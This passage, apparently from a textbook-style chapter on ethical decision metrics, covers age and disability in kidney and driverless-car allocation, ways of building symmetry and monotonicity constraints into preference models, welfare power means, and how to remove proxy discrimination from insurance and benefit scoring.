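Even if constraints can override the data, data are still needed to set the weights that the constraints leave open. With race and gender excluded, the table still implies that a felony charge counts for about as much as two prior offences, although a researcher would need to refit the model to get exact figures. Principles of equal treatment do not determine that ratio. Monotonicity rules out rewarding people for extra offences but does not determine how much each one should count, and anonymity does not settle whether a patient's dependants matter.

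The objection is stronger when there are more constraints. A kidney metric that had to ignore age, health, behaviour, dependants and waiting time could only allocate kidneys by lottery, and survey answers would then have no effect. Each constraint therefore needs its own justification. Age and disability are the hardest cases, because both affect how much a person could gain from treatment.

### Age

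In the Moral Machine, visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. By contrast, the ninth rule of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

The commission shared some of the visitors' preferences. It put human life above animals and property, and accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. But it forbade setting one victim off against another or sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk.

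German law then took up the central idea. The Bundesregierung's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation. Under the law that followed in 2021, a vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering people, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), amended by a law of May 2026, sets the rules for approving and operating such vehicles.

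The argument about hostile judgements does not support the German rule on age. A person who spares a child over a pensioner may simply think that the child has more to lose. A more precise version of this view is the "fair innings" argument that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, say 70 years, and that those who have not yet had it should have priority over those who have.

This kind of age preference can follow from an anonymous metric. Suppose a car can save either a person of 20 or a person of 60, and whoever survives will live to 80. Saving the younger person produces lifespans of 80 and 60 years, and saving the older one produces lifespans of 20 and 80. A metric that depends only on lifespans, and not on whose they are, ranks 80 and 60 higher whether it uses the total or the shorter lifespan. Unlike a rule that favours one race, a rule that favours the young can also treat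 everyone alike over a whole lifetime, because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age.

Those who insist on equal worth reply that each person has the same claim to go on living, however long they have already lived. This reply carries particular weight in German constitutional thinking. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that all people have equal worth and that human dignity forbids reducing anyone to an object, a mere means or an interchangeable quantity. If the state let algorithms decide who lives and who dies, people could think it approved of the view that some lives are worth more than others.

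Fair innings also has awkward consequences. A 71-year-old who has been deprived in every way except length of life gets lower priority than a comfortable 69-year-old. If the normal span is each group's life expectancy, women keep their priority to a later age than men because they live longer on average, so the rule conflicts with invariance to sex.

Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat children and elderly people equally when they had that option, so public opinion does not settle the matter. Context may matter too, because a car would have to estimate a stranger's age in an instant, whereas a transplant service knows the patient's age and has time to explain its reasons. One can therefore accept the German rule for cars and still think that age should count in allocating kidneys. American regulators faced a different kind of decision when they stopped assigning a lower value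 to older lives in 2003.

### Disability

Health services often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. QALYs are years of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for being dead. Researchers estimate the weights by asking members of the public to imagine living in a given state of health. In a time trade-off, the respondent compares ten years in that state with a shorter life in full health. If they find six healthy years just as good, the weight is 6/10 = 0.6. In a standard gamble, the respondent compares that state with a treatment that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. If they are indifferent when p is 0.6, the weight is again 0.6.

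Suppose a drug adds ten years to the life of a patient whose disability has a weight of 0.6, without changing the disability. It produces 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs, whereas the same ten years for a patient in full health would count as 10. An insurer that pays up to $100,000 per QALY would spend up to $600,000 on the disabled patient and $1 million on the other. This violates invariance to disability, because the two patients gain the same number of years and differ only in the protected trait.

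The respondents said how they would trade length of life against health for *themselves*, which in Dworkin's terms is a personal preference. The discrimination arises when an institution uses those answers to compare the claims of different people, so the respondents need not have been prejudiced. The answers may also be inaccurate, since people who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher than the public does.

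Defenders of QALYs reply that the measure values improvements in health, not people. It satisfies a form of anonymity because a QALY counts the same whoever receives it. Giving lower weights to years lived with a disability also helps disabled people when a treatment could improve their condition. Raising a patient's health from 0.6 to 1 for ten years is worth 4 QALYs. If every year of life counted as 1 regardless of health, the same improvement would be worth 0 QALYs, and the measure would provide no reason to fund it.

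The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, uses a compromise measure called the "equal value of life years gained". It keeps the quality weights for years the patient would have lived anyway, but counts every added year equally. In its simplest form, the ten added years count as ten for both patients.

The equal-value measure ignores how healthy the patient is during the added years. Suppose a second drug also adds ten years for the disabled patient, but raises their health from 0.6 to 0.9 during those years. It scores 9 QALYs, against 6 for the first drug. The equal-value measure scores both drugs at 10, even though the patient would surely want the better health. It never ranks the better drug lower, so it satisfies weak monotonicity, but not strict monotonicity, which requires more health to raise the score. No measure can count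 added years equally whatever the patient's health and also give credit for better health during those years.

American law has mostly favoured invariance. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officials held that the plan's use of a telephone survey about quality of life in various states of health conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people, from basing coverage on cost-per-QALY thresholds or similar measures that discount a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies a related restriction to Medicare's drug price negotiations. A 2024 federal regulation forbids recipients of federal health funds to deny care based on measures that discount life extension because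 of disability.

As of 2026, these limits still apply to particular uses of the measure, not to its calculation. An economist may publish a drug's cost per QALY, and a private analyst may recommend a price based on it, but Medicare may not use that figure as a threshold for coverage. The restrictions also don't require full invariance to disability. They target measures that place a lower value on extending disabled people's lives, but allow weights that measure how much a treatment improves a patient's health.

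## Restricting the model so that it satisfies the constraints

A constraint such as order symmetry or monotonicity has no effect until a modeller builds it into the metric. The surest way is to use a formula that always satisfies it. Weaker methods correct a finished model, or only bring the estimates closer to satisfying the constraint.

### Choosing the form

A model that sees only the difference between two patients' scores obeys order symmetry automatically. Let t = s(a) − s(b) and P(a over b) = σ(t), where σ is a curve with the property σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), such as the logistic or probit curve. Swapping the patients turns t into −t, so

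P(b over a) = σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t) = 1 − P(a over b)

This holds for every pair, including pairs unlike any in the survey.

A general-purpose classifier is not guaranteed to be symmetric. If a logistic regression takes the two patients' features, a and b, as separate inputs, its log-odds are u·a + v·b + c, and it is symmetric only if v = −u and c = 0. Without these restrictions, it might give a weight of 0.50 to a dependant of the first patient and −0.45 to a dependant of the second. The modeller can prevent this by supplying only the differences a − b and leaving out the constant c.

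The restriction can distort the weights if position influenced the answers. Suppose respondents add 0.4 to the score of whichever patient comes first, and the survey usually lists the patient with more dependants first. If the model has no term for position, its estimated weight for dependants will include part of that bonus. Randomising the order largely avoids the problem. If it is too late to randomise, the modeller can keep the position term c while estimating the weights and drop it before using the metric.

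Order symmetry does not rule out circular preferences. Suppose three patients have scores of 1, 2 and 4. The gap is different for each pair, so under a σ that is not always increasing, the first patient could be chosen over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each 90% of the time. An increasing σ prevents this because the patient with the higher score is then always more likely to be chosen.

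### Deriving the form from axioms

The form can also follow from conditions on the choices themselves. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, start from four axioms:

- *Complementarity* is order symmetry.
- *Weak transitivity* requires P(a over c) to be a continuous function of P(a over b) and P(b over c).
- *Codomain span* requires that, for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some rival exists against which people would choose the option with that probability.
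- *Noninteractive compositionality* requires that, if two changes affect different features of an option, the effect of making both follows from the effects of making each alone.

The first three axioms imply that P(a over b) = σ(h(a) − h(b)), where h is a score and σ is an increasing curve with the symmetry described above. The main step in the proof shows that probabilities must add up along a chain of comparisons once the inverse of σ has converted them to a suitable scale. With the logistic curve, that scale is log-odds. If people choose a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1.0 for each comparison and 2.0 in total, so people must choose a over c 88% of the time.

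The fourth axiom splits the score into a separate function for each feature:

h(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + ... + h_d(x_d)

This gives a two-stage model that first converts each feature into a contribution, then adds up the contributions and compares the patients. A contribution need not be proportional to its feature, so the model can represent the people in the kidney interviews who counted dependants only as yes or no, or who ignored waiting time below five years. A relaxed version of the fourth axiom lets the value of one feature change how another counts. For example, years of life gained could matter only for patients without dependants.

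Under stronger assumptions, the model reduces to familiar ones. If every contribution is proportional to its feature, the score is a weighted sum. If there are at least three options, and adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two others, σ must be logistic.

The theorem does not show that survey respondents follow such a model. In one of the kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues used, four features with three levels each allowed only 81 different patients, too few to produce every possible probability. The axioms also exclude choices made with certainty, so the theory does not cover someone who would never give a kidney to a patient sure to reject it.

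The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in another, using data that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. Participants had given an average of more than 300 usable answers each. The researchers trained each model on 70% of a person's answers and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. They also simulated five decision-makers who used rules of thumb.

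| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic model on feature differences | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network classifier | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Additive model with spline curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Bradley-Terry with neural-network scores | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model matches or outperforms every alternative, but its lead over the logistic model on real people is at most one point, with a standard deviation of about five. The stronger reason to use it is that it can reveal how a person reasons. For one participant, it showed that the step from no dependants to one mattered far more than the step from one to two, and that life gained mattered only for patients without dependants. The logistic model missed both patterns. Whether users would understand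 or trust such a model is untested.

The two-stage model beat the logistic model and the neural network for every simulated person except one, who chose whichever patient was ahead on more features. The axioms fail for that rule because it can produce circular choices. Suppose three patients have values of (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three features and are otherwise equal. The first is ahead of the second on two features, the second is ahead of the third on two, and the third is ahead of the first on two, so no score can reproduce these choices.

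Cousins and colleagues accept that real people sometimes violate complementarity and transitivity. A model that rules out such violations may describe how people would like to decide more accurately than how they actually decide. That may be an advantage for a metric that will rank patients, but it makes the model less useful as psychology.

### Shared and signed parameters

A modeller can impose many constraints by restricting the parameters. Equality constraints make several parameters share one value. Suppose a survey estimates the weight on a dependant as 0.2 for male patients (variance 0.01) and 0.6 for female patients (variance 0.04, larger because fewer of them appeared). Invariance to sex requires the same weight for both.

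Averaging the two estimates afterwards gives 0.40. Imposing equality during estimation means looking for the one weight w that best fits all the answers. If the estimates are independent and roughly normal, this w minimises

(w − 0.2)² / 0.01 + (w − 0.6)² / 0.04

The solution weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

w = (0.2/0.01 + 0.6/0.04) / (1/0.01 + 1/0.04) = 35/125 = 0.28

The constrained estimate has a variance of 1/125 = 0.008. Averaging the two estimates afterwards also satisfies the constraint, but the average has a variance of (0.01 + 0.04)/4 = 0.0125, which is worse than the male estimate's 0.01, because it gives the less precise estimate equal weight.

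That comparison assumes the true weights are equal. If respondents really give more weight to women's dependants, 0.28 is closer to the male figure only because the survey contained more men. A modeller who wants both judgements to have equal influence then has a reason to prefer 0.40.

Monotonicity calls for signed parameters. In a weighted sum, the modeller forbids negative weights on goods and refits the rest. A curve needs more restrictions. Wang and Gupta describe each feature's contribution by 20 points joined by straight lines, and require each point to be at least as high as the one before. During training, the software repeatedly replaces any curve that breaks the rule with the nearest one that obeys it. For example, if four successive points have heights of 1.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 2.0, the nearest rising curve has heights of 1.0, 1.4, 1.4 and 2.0. (Researchers who learn distances use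 a similar step to keep the matrix positive semidefinite.)

The guarantee doesn't depend on the data, which matters most where data are scarce. In records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, only 122 training examples concerned people three or more months behind on a payment. An unconstrained model predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind than among those two or three months behind. A lender who used it would have rewarded people for paying later. The constrained model didn't have this pattern and was just as accurate, at 81.60% against 81.55% for the unconstrained model.

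With all 24 features and six constraints, accuracy on new cases fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute this to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. But a drop of more than a point is large for a test set of about 6,000 people, so the constraints may have made the model less accurate.

In another test, the researchers ranked 619,327 requests for school funding and required that greater poverty never lower a request's score. The model's ability to pick out successful requests did not change. The largest advantage of a less poor group of schools over a poorer one fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points.

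The modeller still has to choose the direction of each constraint. Cousins and colleagues required each contribution to rise throughout or fall throughout, but learned the direction from the data. This removes erratic curves, but a model can still penalise patients for having dependants. The method also needs features with a natural order, so it does not apply directly to photographs or addresses.

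### Averaging over a group of transformations

A modeller who cannot change a model's internal structure can still make its outputs symmetric. The method requires a group of transformations, which is a set that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and the result of applying any two in succession. "Leave the order alone" and "swap the patients" form a group of two. For a group G with |G| members, the averaged model is

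f̄(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(gx), summed over every g in G

To prove that f̄ is invariant, apply any transformation h from the group to x:

f̄(hx) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(ghx) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(g′x) = f̄(x)

The second step holds because, as g runs through the group, g′ = gh also takes every value in the group exactly once.

Order symmetry needs a small change, because swapping the patients should reverse the probability, not leave it alone. The averaged probability is

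P̄(a over b) = ½ × [P(a over b) + 1 − P(b over a)]

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to patient *a* when *a* comes first, and 0.40 to patient *b* when *b* comes first. The second answer implies 0.60 for *a*. Averaging 0.70 and 0.60 gives 0.65 for *a* and leaves 0.35 for *b*, in either order. Goel and colleagues used this correction for their Moral Machine network.

f̄ satisfies the constraint exactly, however erratic the original model f is. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) also shows that f̄ is the closest invariant function to f in mean squared distance, provided that every transformed version of a case is equally likely. Computing f̄ takes one run of the model per transformation. Order symmetry for a pair takes two runs, but making a metric ignore the order of ten people takes 3,628,800. This method can't enforce monotonicity,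 because monotonicity compares a better case with a worse one instead of treating two cases as equivalent.

Canonization puts every case into a standard arrangement before the model processes it. Like averaging, it guarantees invariance, but it needs only one run of the model. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) compares the two methods. The choice of arrangement can have moral consequences. Suppose a hospital's model gives a bonus to whichever patient is listed first, and the software always lists the older patient first. The system satisfies order symmetry, because the verdict no longer depends on the order in which the patients were entered, but the older patient always gets the bonus.

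### Transformed copies and penalties

Data augmentation changes the training data rather than the model. For every answer that prefers a to b with a on the left, the modeller adds a copy with a on the right, so the data favour neither position. For an ordinary weighted sum, adding every transformed copy has the same effect as constraining the weights, but a flexible model can still treat the two orders differently in cases outside the training data.

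If the symmetry group is large, the modeller can add only some of the copies. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that, for certain regression methods, a small random selection gives the full statistical benefit of the symmetry on average, but that exact invariance requires the whole group if the model is flexible enough. A few copies may therefore be enough for accurate predictions, but not for a rule that forbids any difference in treatment.

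The remaining asymmetry can shrink slowly. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) compares the error left after T random rotations with a curve proportional to 1/√T. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many rotations. In the paper's simulations, choosing rotations systematically did about ten times better than choosing them at random.

For many common measures of error, a model's averaged outputs also fit transformed data at least as well as its original outputs do. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that if the measure of error is convex, the error of an average is never more than the average of the errors. Suppose people chose a, and the model's output for a was 0.70 in one order and 0.60 in the other. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.125,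 while the averaged output of 0.65 has a squared error of 0.1225.

A penalty is weaker still, because the modeller trades the constraint off against the fit to the data. For the weights on men's and women's dependants, a penalised fit minimises

(w₁ − 0.2)² / 0.01 + (w₂ − 0.6)² / 0.04 + λ(w₁ − w₂)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 20, the weights become 0.24 and 0.44. With λ = 180 they become 0.27 and 0.31. They approach the constrained value of 0.28 as λ grows but never quite meet.

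A fixed penalty also has less effect as the survey grows. If a survey a hundred times as large produced the same two estimates, their variances would be a hundredth as large, and with λ = 20 the weights would stay at 0.20 and 0.60. The discrimination would therefore return as the estimates became more precise. A penalty suits a constraint that is only probably right, such as the assumption that two groups of respondents have similar weights, but not one that people regard as binding.

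### When a symmetry reduces error

If the symmetry holds, imposing it usually improves predictions. Elesedy and Zaidi split any model f into f̄, its average over all transformed versions of a case, and the remainder f − f̄. If the true function is invariant and all transformed versions of a case are equally likely, replacing f with f̄ lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the remainder.

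For linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs, they calculate the size of the gain. With n examples, d features and noise of variance v, it is

v × k / (n − d − 1)

if n is greater than d + 1. Here k is the number of independent directions in the weights that the symmetry rules out. Suppose an official evaluates outcomes by adding up ten people's welfare with equal weights, plus noise of variance 1. Ordinary regression has ten weights to estimate, while anonymity leaves one, so k = 9. With 50 evaluations, the expected error beyond the noise is 10/39, or about 0.26. Averaging the weights removes 9/39 of it and leaves about 0.03. With 1,011 evaluations the gain is only 0.009, because the data have nearly established the symmetry by themselves.

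Flexible models need far more data to learn a constraint that isn't built into them. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) includes a test in which the right answer depends on the median, spread and range of a list of numbers, but not on their order. With lists of 32 numbers and 1,000 examples, an unconstrained model was right 70.8% of the time and an order-invariant model 97.8%. With 100,000 examples, the figures were 81.0% and 99.3%. The same paper reports that a symmetry penalty helped less as the data grew, and eventually made results worse.

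Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* that when the data are lopsided, averaging a fitted linear model over a true symmetry can increase its error without limit. Suppose each extra year of life truly adds 0.10 to the log-odds of a patient being chosen for a kidney, position has no effect, and the survey almost always lists first a patient who would gain about ten more years than the other. A regression could mistakenly give each year a weight of 0.04 and the first position a bonus of 0.6. Within the survey this predicts the right log-odds, 10 × 0.04 + 0.6 = 1.0. Averaging over both orders cancels the bonus and leaves 0.4, so the predicted share choosing the patient who gains more falls from 73% to 60%. Refitting the model without the bonus would give the correct weight of 0.10 and a prediction of 73%.

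In their linear setting, Lawrence and colleagues find that constraining the fit always helps when there are comfortably more examples than features, even if the data are lopsided. When there are more features than examples, it can also hurt. They suggest checking the data for symmetry by training a classifier to tell the original cases from randomly transformed ones. Accuracy near 50% means the data are symmetric, while much higher accuracy is a sign that some versions of a case are rare.

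Imposing a false symmetry on a model gives it a minimum error rate. An invariant model must give the same verdict on every version of a case, so at best it matches the most common verdict and gets the others wrong. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a symmetry links two cases that make up 30% and 40% of the data but have opposite labels. An invariant model must therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time, however much data it has.

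Imposing a symmetry that is too small is safer than imposing one that is too large. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) averaged the same twenty models over several groups of transformations. Groups smaller than the true one gave part of the benefit without changing accuracy. Groups that mixed cases with different labels reduced accuracy, so checking predictions against known labels exposed the mistake.

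That check can mislead when the symmetry is a moral requirement, because a model that copies respondents' prejudice predicts their answers better. If accuracy falls when the model is made invariant to race, the loss may just measure how much discrimination the constraint has removed, whereas a loss from imposing order symmetry suggests a fault in the survey or the model.

### A family of welfare functions with one parameter

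Several constraints together can leave very little for the data to settle. A social welfare function W takes everyone's welfare levels u₁, ..., u_n and returns a single number for the outcome. Assume that W is continuous, that it rises whenever someone becomes better off, and that people whose welfare is the same in two outcomes do not affect which is better. This last condition is called separability. With at least three people, the conditions imply that W ranks outcomes by a sum

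φ₁(u₁) + φ₂(u₂) + ... + φ_n(u_n)

in which each φ is an increasing curve. Anonymity then requires the same curve φ for everyone, because otherwise swapping two people's welfare levels could change the total.

Scale invariance, the condition that changing the unit of welfare for everyone never changes the ranking, eliminates most of the remaining curves. For example, φ(u) = −e^(−u) ranks welfare levels of (2, 2) above (1, 4), with totals of −0.27 and −0.39. If the unit becomes ten times as large, the same outcomes are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), and the ranking reverses, with totals of −1.64 and −1.58. Powers u^p avoid this because multiplying every u by c multiplies every total by c^p. The logarithm also avoids it because the same change adds the same constant to every total. Only these curves and rescaled versions of them satisfy the condition.

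The last step expresses the result as the equal level of welfare that would be just as good for everyone. This gives the power mean:

M_p(u) = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + ... + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. For welfare levels of 1 and 4:

| p | Value of the outcome (1, 4) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 |
| 0 | √(1 × 4) = 2 |
| −1 | 2/(1/1 + 1/4) = 1.6 |

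A lower p gives more priority to the worse-off. As p falls without limit, the value approaches the welfare of the worst-off person, which is 1. If p is above 1, an unequal split of a given total scores higher than an equal one, so anyone who thinks the equal split is at least as good must also require p ≤ 1.

The axioms are open to dispute. Someone who cares about the gap between the best-off and the worst-off will reject separability, because people unaffected by a choice can still determine how large that gap is. Scale invariance ensures that changing the units of welfare doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, but moving the zero point still can. With p = −1, giving both people 1.8 is better than (1, 4). If a researcher adds 10 to every welfare level, the equal outcome has a value of 11.8 and the unequal one, now (11, 14), has a value of about 12.3, so the unequal outcome ranks higher.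 The method therefore needs a meaningful zero for welfare as well as a unit.

### Learning the parameter from judgements

Each choice between outcomes narrows the range of p. An official who prefers 1.8 for both people to (1, 4) must have a p below about −0.45. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how many such judgements a learner needs. They use a weighted power mean, in which person i has a weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1:

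M(u; w, p) = (w₁u₁^p + ... + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p)

Setting every weight to 1/d imposes anonymity. If the weights are unknown, the learner has to estimate them as well as p.

With d people, and the accuracy and confidence held fixed, the number of judgements their bounds require grows as follows:

| Type of judgement | Known weights | Unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| A number for each outcome's value | Does not grow with d | d log d |
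| A choice between two outcomes | log d | d log d |

Imposing anonymity therefore greatly reduces the data needed when many people are involved. The log d for choices appears even when p is the only unknown, because the preferred outcome can switch back and forth several times as p rises, so one answer does not always put p on one side of a single cut-off.

These bounds describe how the need for data grows, but they are not estimates of how many questions a survey needs. With 18 people and equal weights, the bound for choices guarantees with 95% confidence a rule within ten percentage points of the best achievable error only after about four million comparisons. With unknown weights, it takes about 300 million. The guarantee covers the worst possible distribution of cases, and ordinary cases need far fewer comparisons.

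Mistaken answers raise the requirement. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10% and 25 for 40%. Pardeshi and colleagues also analyse the more realistic logistic random-utility model, with the logarithm of the power mean as the score:

P(u over v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(ln M(u; w, p) − ln M(v; w, p))))

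A larger τ means more reliable choices.

The model is hard to fit because the error can have several low points as p and the weights vary. Pardeshi and colleagues try a grid of values for p, search for the best weights at each one, and keep the combination that fits best. They tested this method using data from a charity that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how much each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of possible recipients. The researchers chose a true p and true weights, generated noisy judgements from them, and checked whether the method could recover both.

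The estimated weights came closer to the true ones as the data grew. The estimates of p also came closer to the true value when the data gave a numerical value for each outcome. When the data consisted of choices, p was harder to estimate if its true value was −1.62 than if it was 1.62, probably because changing p affects the predictions less when p is negative. This makes it harder to study officials who give strong priority to the worst-off, since negative values of p represent that priority.

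The simulations show that the method can recover a power mean from judgements that a power mean produced. They didn't use the charity's own decisions, so they aren't evidence that any official reasons this way. As in the PROGRESA study, the analyst also has to know how each option affects each person, and errors in those figures will distort the estimates. If an official follows a rule outside the family, such as bringing everyone up to a minimum and then maximising the total, the best-fitting p won't describe either part of the rule.

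## Removing the influence of a protected trait without passing it to proxies

The most obvious way to make a metric ignore race is to delete race from the data before estimating the weights. The metric is then invariant to race, since two people who differ only in race get the same score. But the other weights can change to compensate for the missing trait, and a feature such as postcode can account for much of the penalty.

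Suppose officials judge applicants for some benefit by the rule

judgement = need − 0.6 × group

where group is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. Half of the applicants are members. In postcode 1 live 80% of members but only 20% of others, and everyone else lives in postcode 2. Postcode has no effect of its own, and need is unrelated to group or postcode.

A modeller drops the group variable and regresses the judgements on need and postcode. In postcode 1, 80% of applicants are members, so the average penalty there is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In postcode 2, 20% are members, so it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The regression therefore gives living in postcode 1 a weight of −0.36. Members are 60 percentage points more likely than others to live there, so their average score is lower by 0.36 × 0.6, or about 0.22, which is more than a third of the original gap of 0.6. The new weight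 also penalises non-members in postcode 1, whom the officials never penalised. They now score 0.36 below equally needy non-members in postcode 2.

Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. In general,

estimated weight on proxy = its own weight + (weight on trait × slope of trait on proxy)

The slope is how much more common the trait is among people with the proxy than among people without it, other features being equal. Here it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the formula gives a weight of 0 + (−0.6 × 0.6) = −0.36. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the weight would still be wrong.

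Deleting the protected trait becomes less effective as more features are added. If the remaining features explain a share R² of the variation in group membership, the remaining gap is 0.6 × R². Postcode alone explains 36%, which leaves a gap of about 0.22. If names and schools raised that share to 90%, the gap would be 0.54, almost the whole penalty of 0.6.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes how to detect the problem by fitting the model with and without the trait and checking whether it relies less on the suspected proxy when the trait is included. In the example, including the trait changes the weight on postcode from −0.36 to 0.

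Deleting postcode as well would solve the problem here, because postcode is irrelevant. But most proxies also carry information that ought to count. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, argue that in criminal justice nearly every input is correlated with race, so deleting all the correlated inputs might leave nothing.

### Estimating with the trait, then neutralising it

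Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that keeps the useful part of proxy features. The modeller first estimates all the weights with the trait included, then scores people after replacing each person's trait with the same value, usually the population average.

In the example, the first step recovers a weight of 1 on need, 0 on postcode and −0.6 on group. The second step sets group to 0.5 for everyone, so the score is need − 0.3 and the gap disappears. Any other common value would give the same ranking. In a model of pairwise comparisons, the trait's contribution cancels out.

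Including the protected trait when estimating the weights limits a legitimate feature's weight to its own predictive effect. In a made-up population of 100 defendants, Yang and Dobbie find that a criminal record adds 71 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing court if the model leaves out race, but 54 if it includes race, so 17 of the 71 points reflect race.

Insurers face the same problem. European rules forbid them to price by sex, directly or indirectly, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Insurance Pricing*. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of someone with permitted features x and protected trait d. Deleting the trait produces the price

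Σ μ(x, d) × P(d given x), summed over d

which uses x to guess d. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022), the proposed price is

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d), summed over d

This averages over the trait in the same proportions for everyone. The paper illustrates it with invented data in which women make up 85% of smokers but 45% of all policyholders:

| | Women's claim rate | Men's claim rate | Price with sex deleted | Discrimination-free price |
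|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

With sex deleted, smokers pay close to the women's rate because most of them are women. The discrimination-free price charges them only for smoking.

The new prices bring in 110.77 against expected claims of 112. The insurer can make up the difference by raising every price by the same amount or the same percentage, or by weighting women's rates at 48.3% in the average instead of 45%. A metric that only ranks people doesn't need this correction.

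Lindholm and colleagues describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as theirs. In the postcode example, averaging over the trait also gives need − 0.3. The averaging formula has the advantage of working with any kind of model, including a neural network.

### What the methods require

The estimation data must record each person's trait, but the trait isn't needed for the people the metric later scores. Insurers often have incomplete records of ethnicity. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, suggest requiring firms to collect such data and to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables. The data must also include people from both groups at each level of the other features. If one feature is attendance at a girls' college, no data can show how much it would cost to insure men who went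 there.

The model must also be correctly specified. If the officials penalise a religion that nobody recorded, postcode can still act as a proxy for it. A missing feature can also distort the weight on the protected trait. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) therefore test how far unmeasured factors could change an estimated disparity.

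Neither method removes a penalty that the officials attach to the proxy. Suppose they take 0.36 from everyone in postcode 1 because they associate that postcode with the group. Postcode then has its own weight, which the regression correctly estimates, and a gap of 0.22 remains after the modeller neutralises group. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) deals with such cases by choosing weights so that changing the proxy has no overall effect on the prediction. This requires a causal model, and someone has to decide that postcode is only a proxy and not a legitimate consideration.

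Interactions need care because the trait can change how much other features count. Suppose officials weight need at 1 for non-members and 0.8 for members. Averaging over the trait gives everyone a weight of 0.9, which treats the groups alike but applies half of the reduction for members to everyone. Yang and Dobbie instead estimate the weights from white people only and apply them to everyone. In this example, that would mean using the non-members' weight of 1. Choosing which group's treatment should be the standard is a moral decision.

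### When need differs between the groups

These methods give the same score to people with the same permitted features, but they do not ensure equal average scores across groups, and they do not satisfy counterfactual fairness. These three requirements lead to different scores when the groups differ in need.

Suppose members have an average need of 5 and others an average of 4. Of this difference, 0.75 exists because doctors refer members for treatment late, and 0.25 because many members happen to come from a polluted region. The officials still subtract 0.6 from members.

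| Requirement | Member's score minus non-member's, if both have a need of 5 | Members' average score minus others' |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralise the trait | 0 | 1 |
| Equal average scores | −1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual fairness | −0.75 | 0.25 |

Neutralising the trait removes the officials' penalty. Members then score higher on average than non-members because they need more. To equalise the averages with a fixed adjustment, the modeller must subtract a point from every member's score.

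Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, summarises counterfactual fairness as the condition that the premium would be the same if the protected trait were different. In the usual causal version, everything the trait has caused changes with it. A member with a need of 5 would have had a need of 4.25 without the late referral, so the metric must give this person the same score as a non-member with a need of 4.25.

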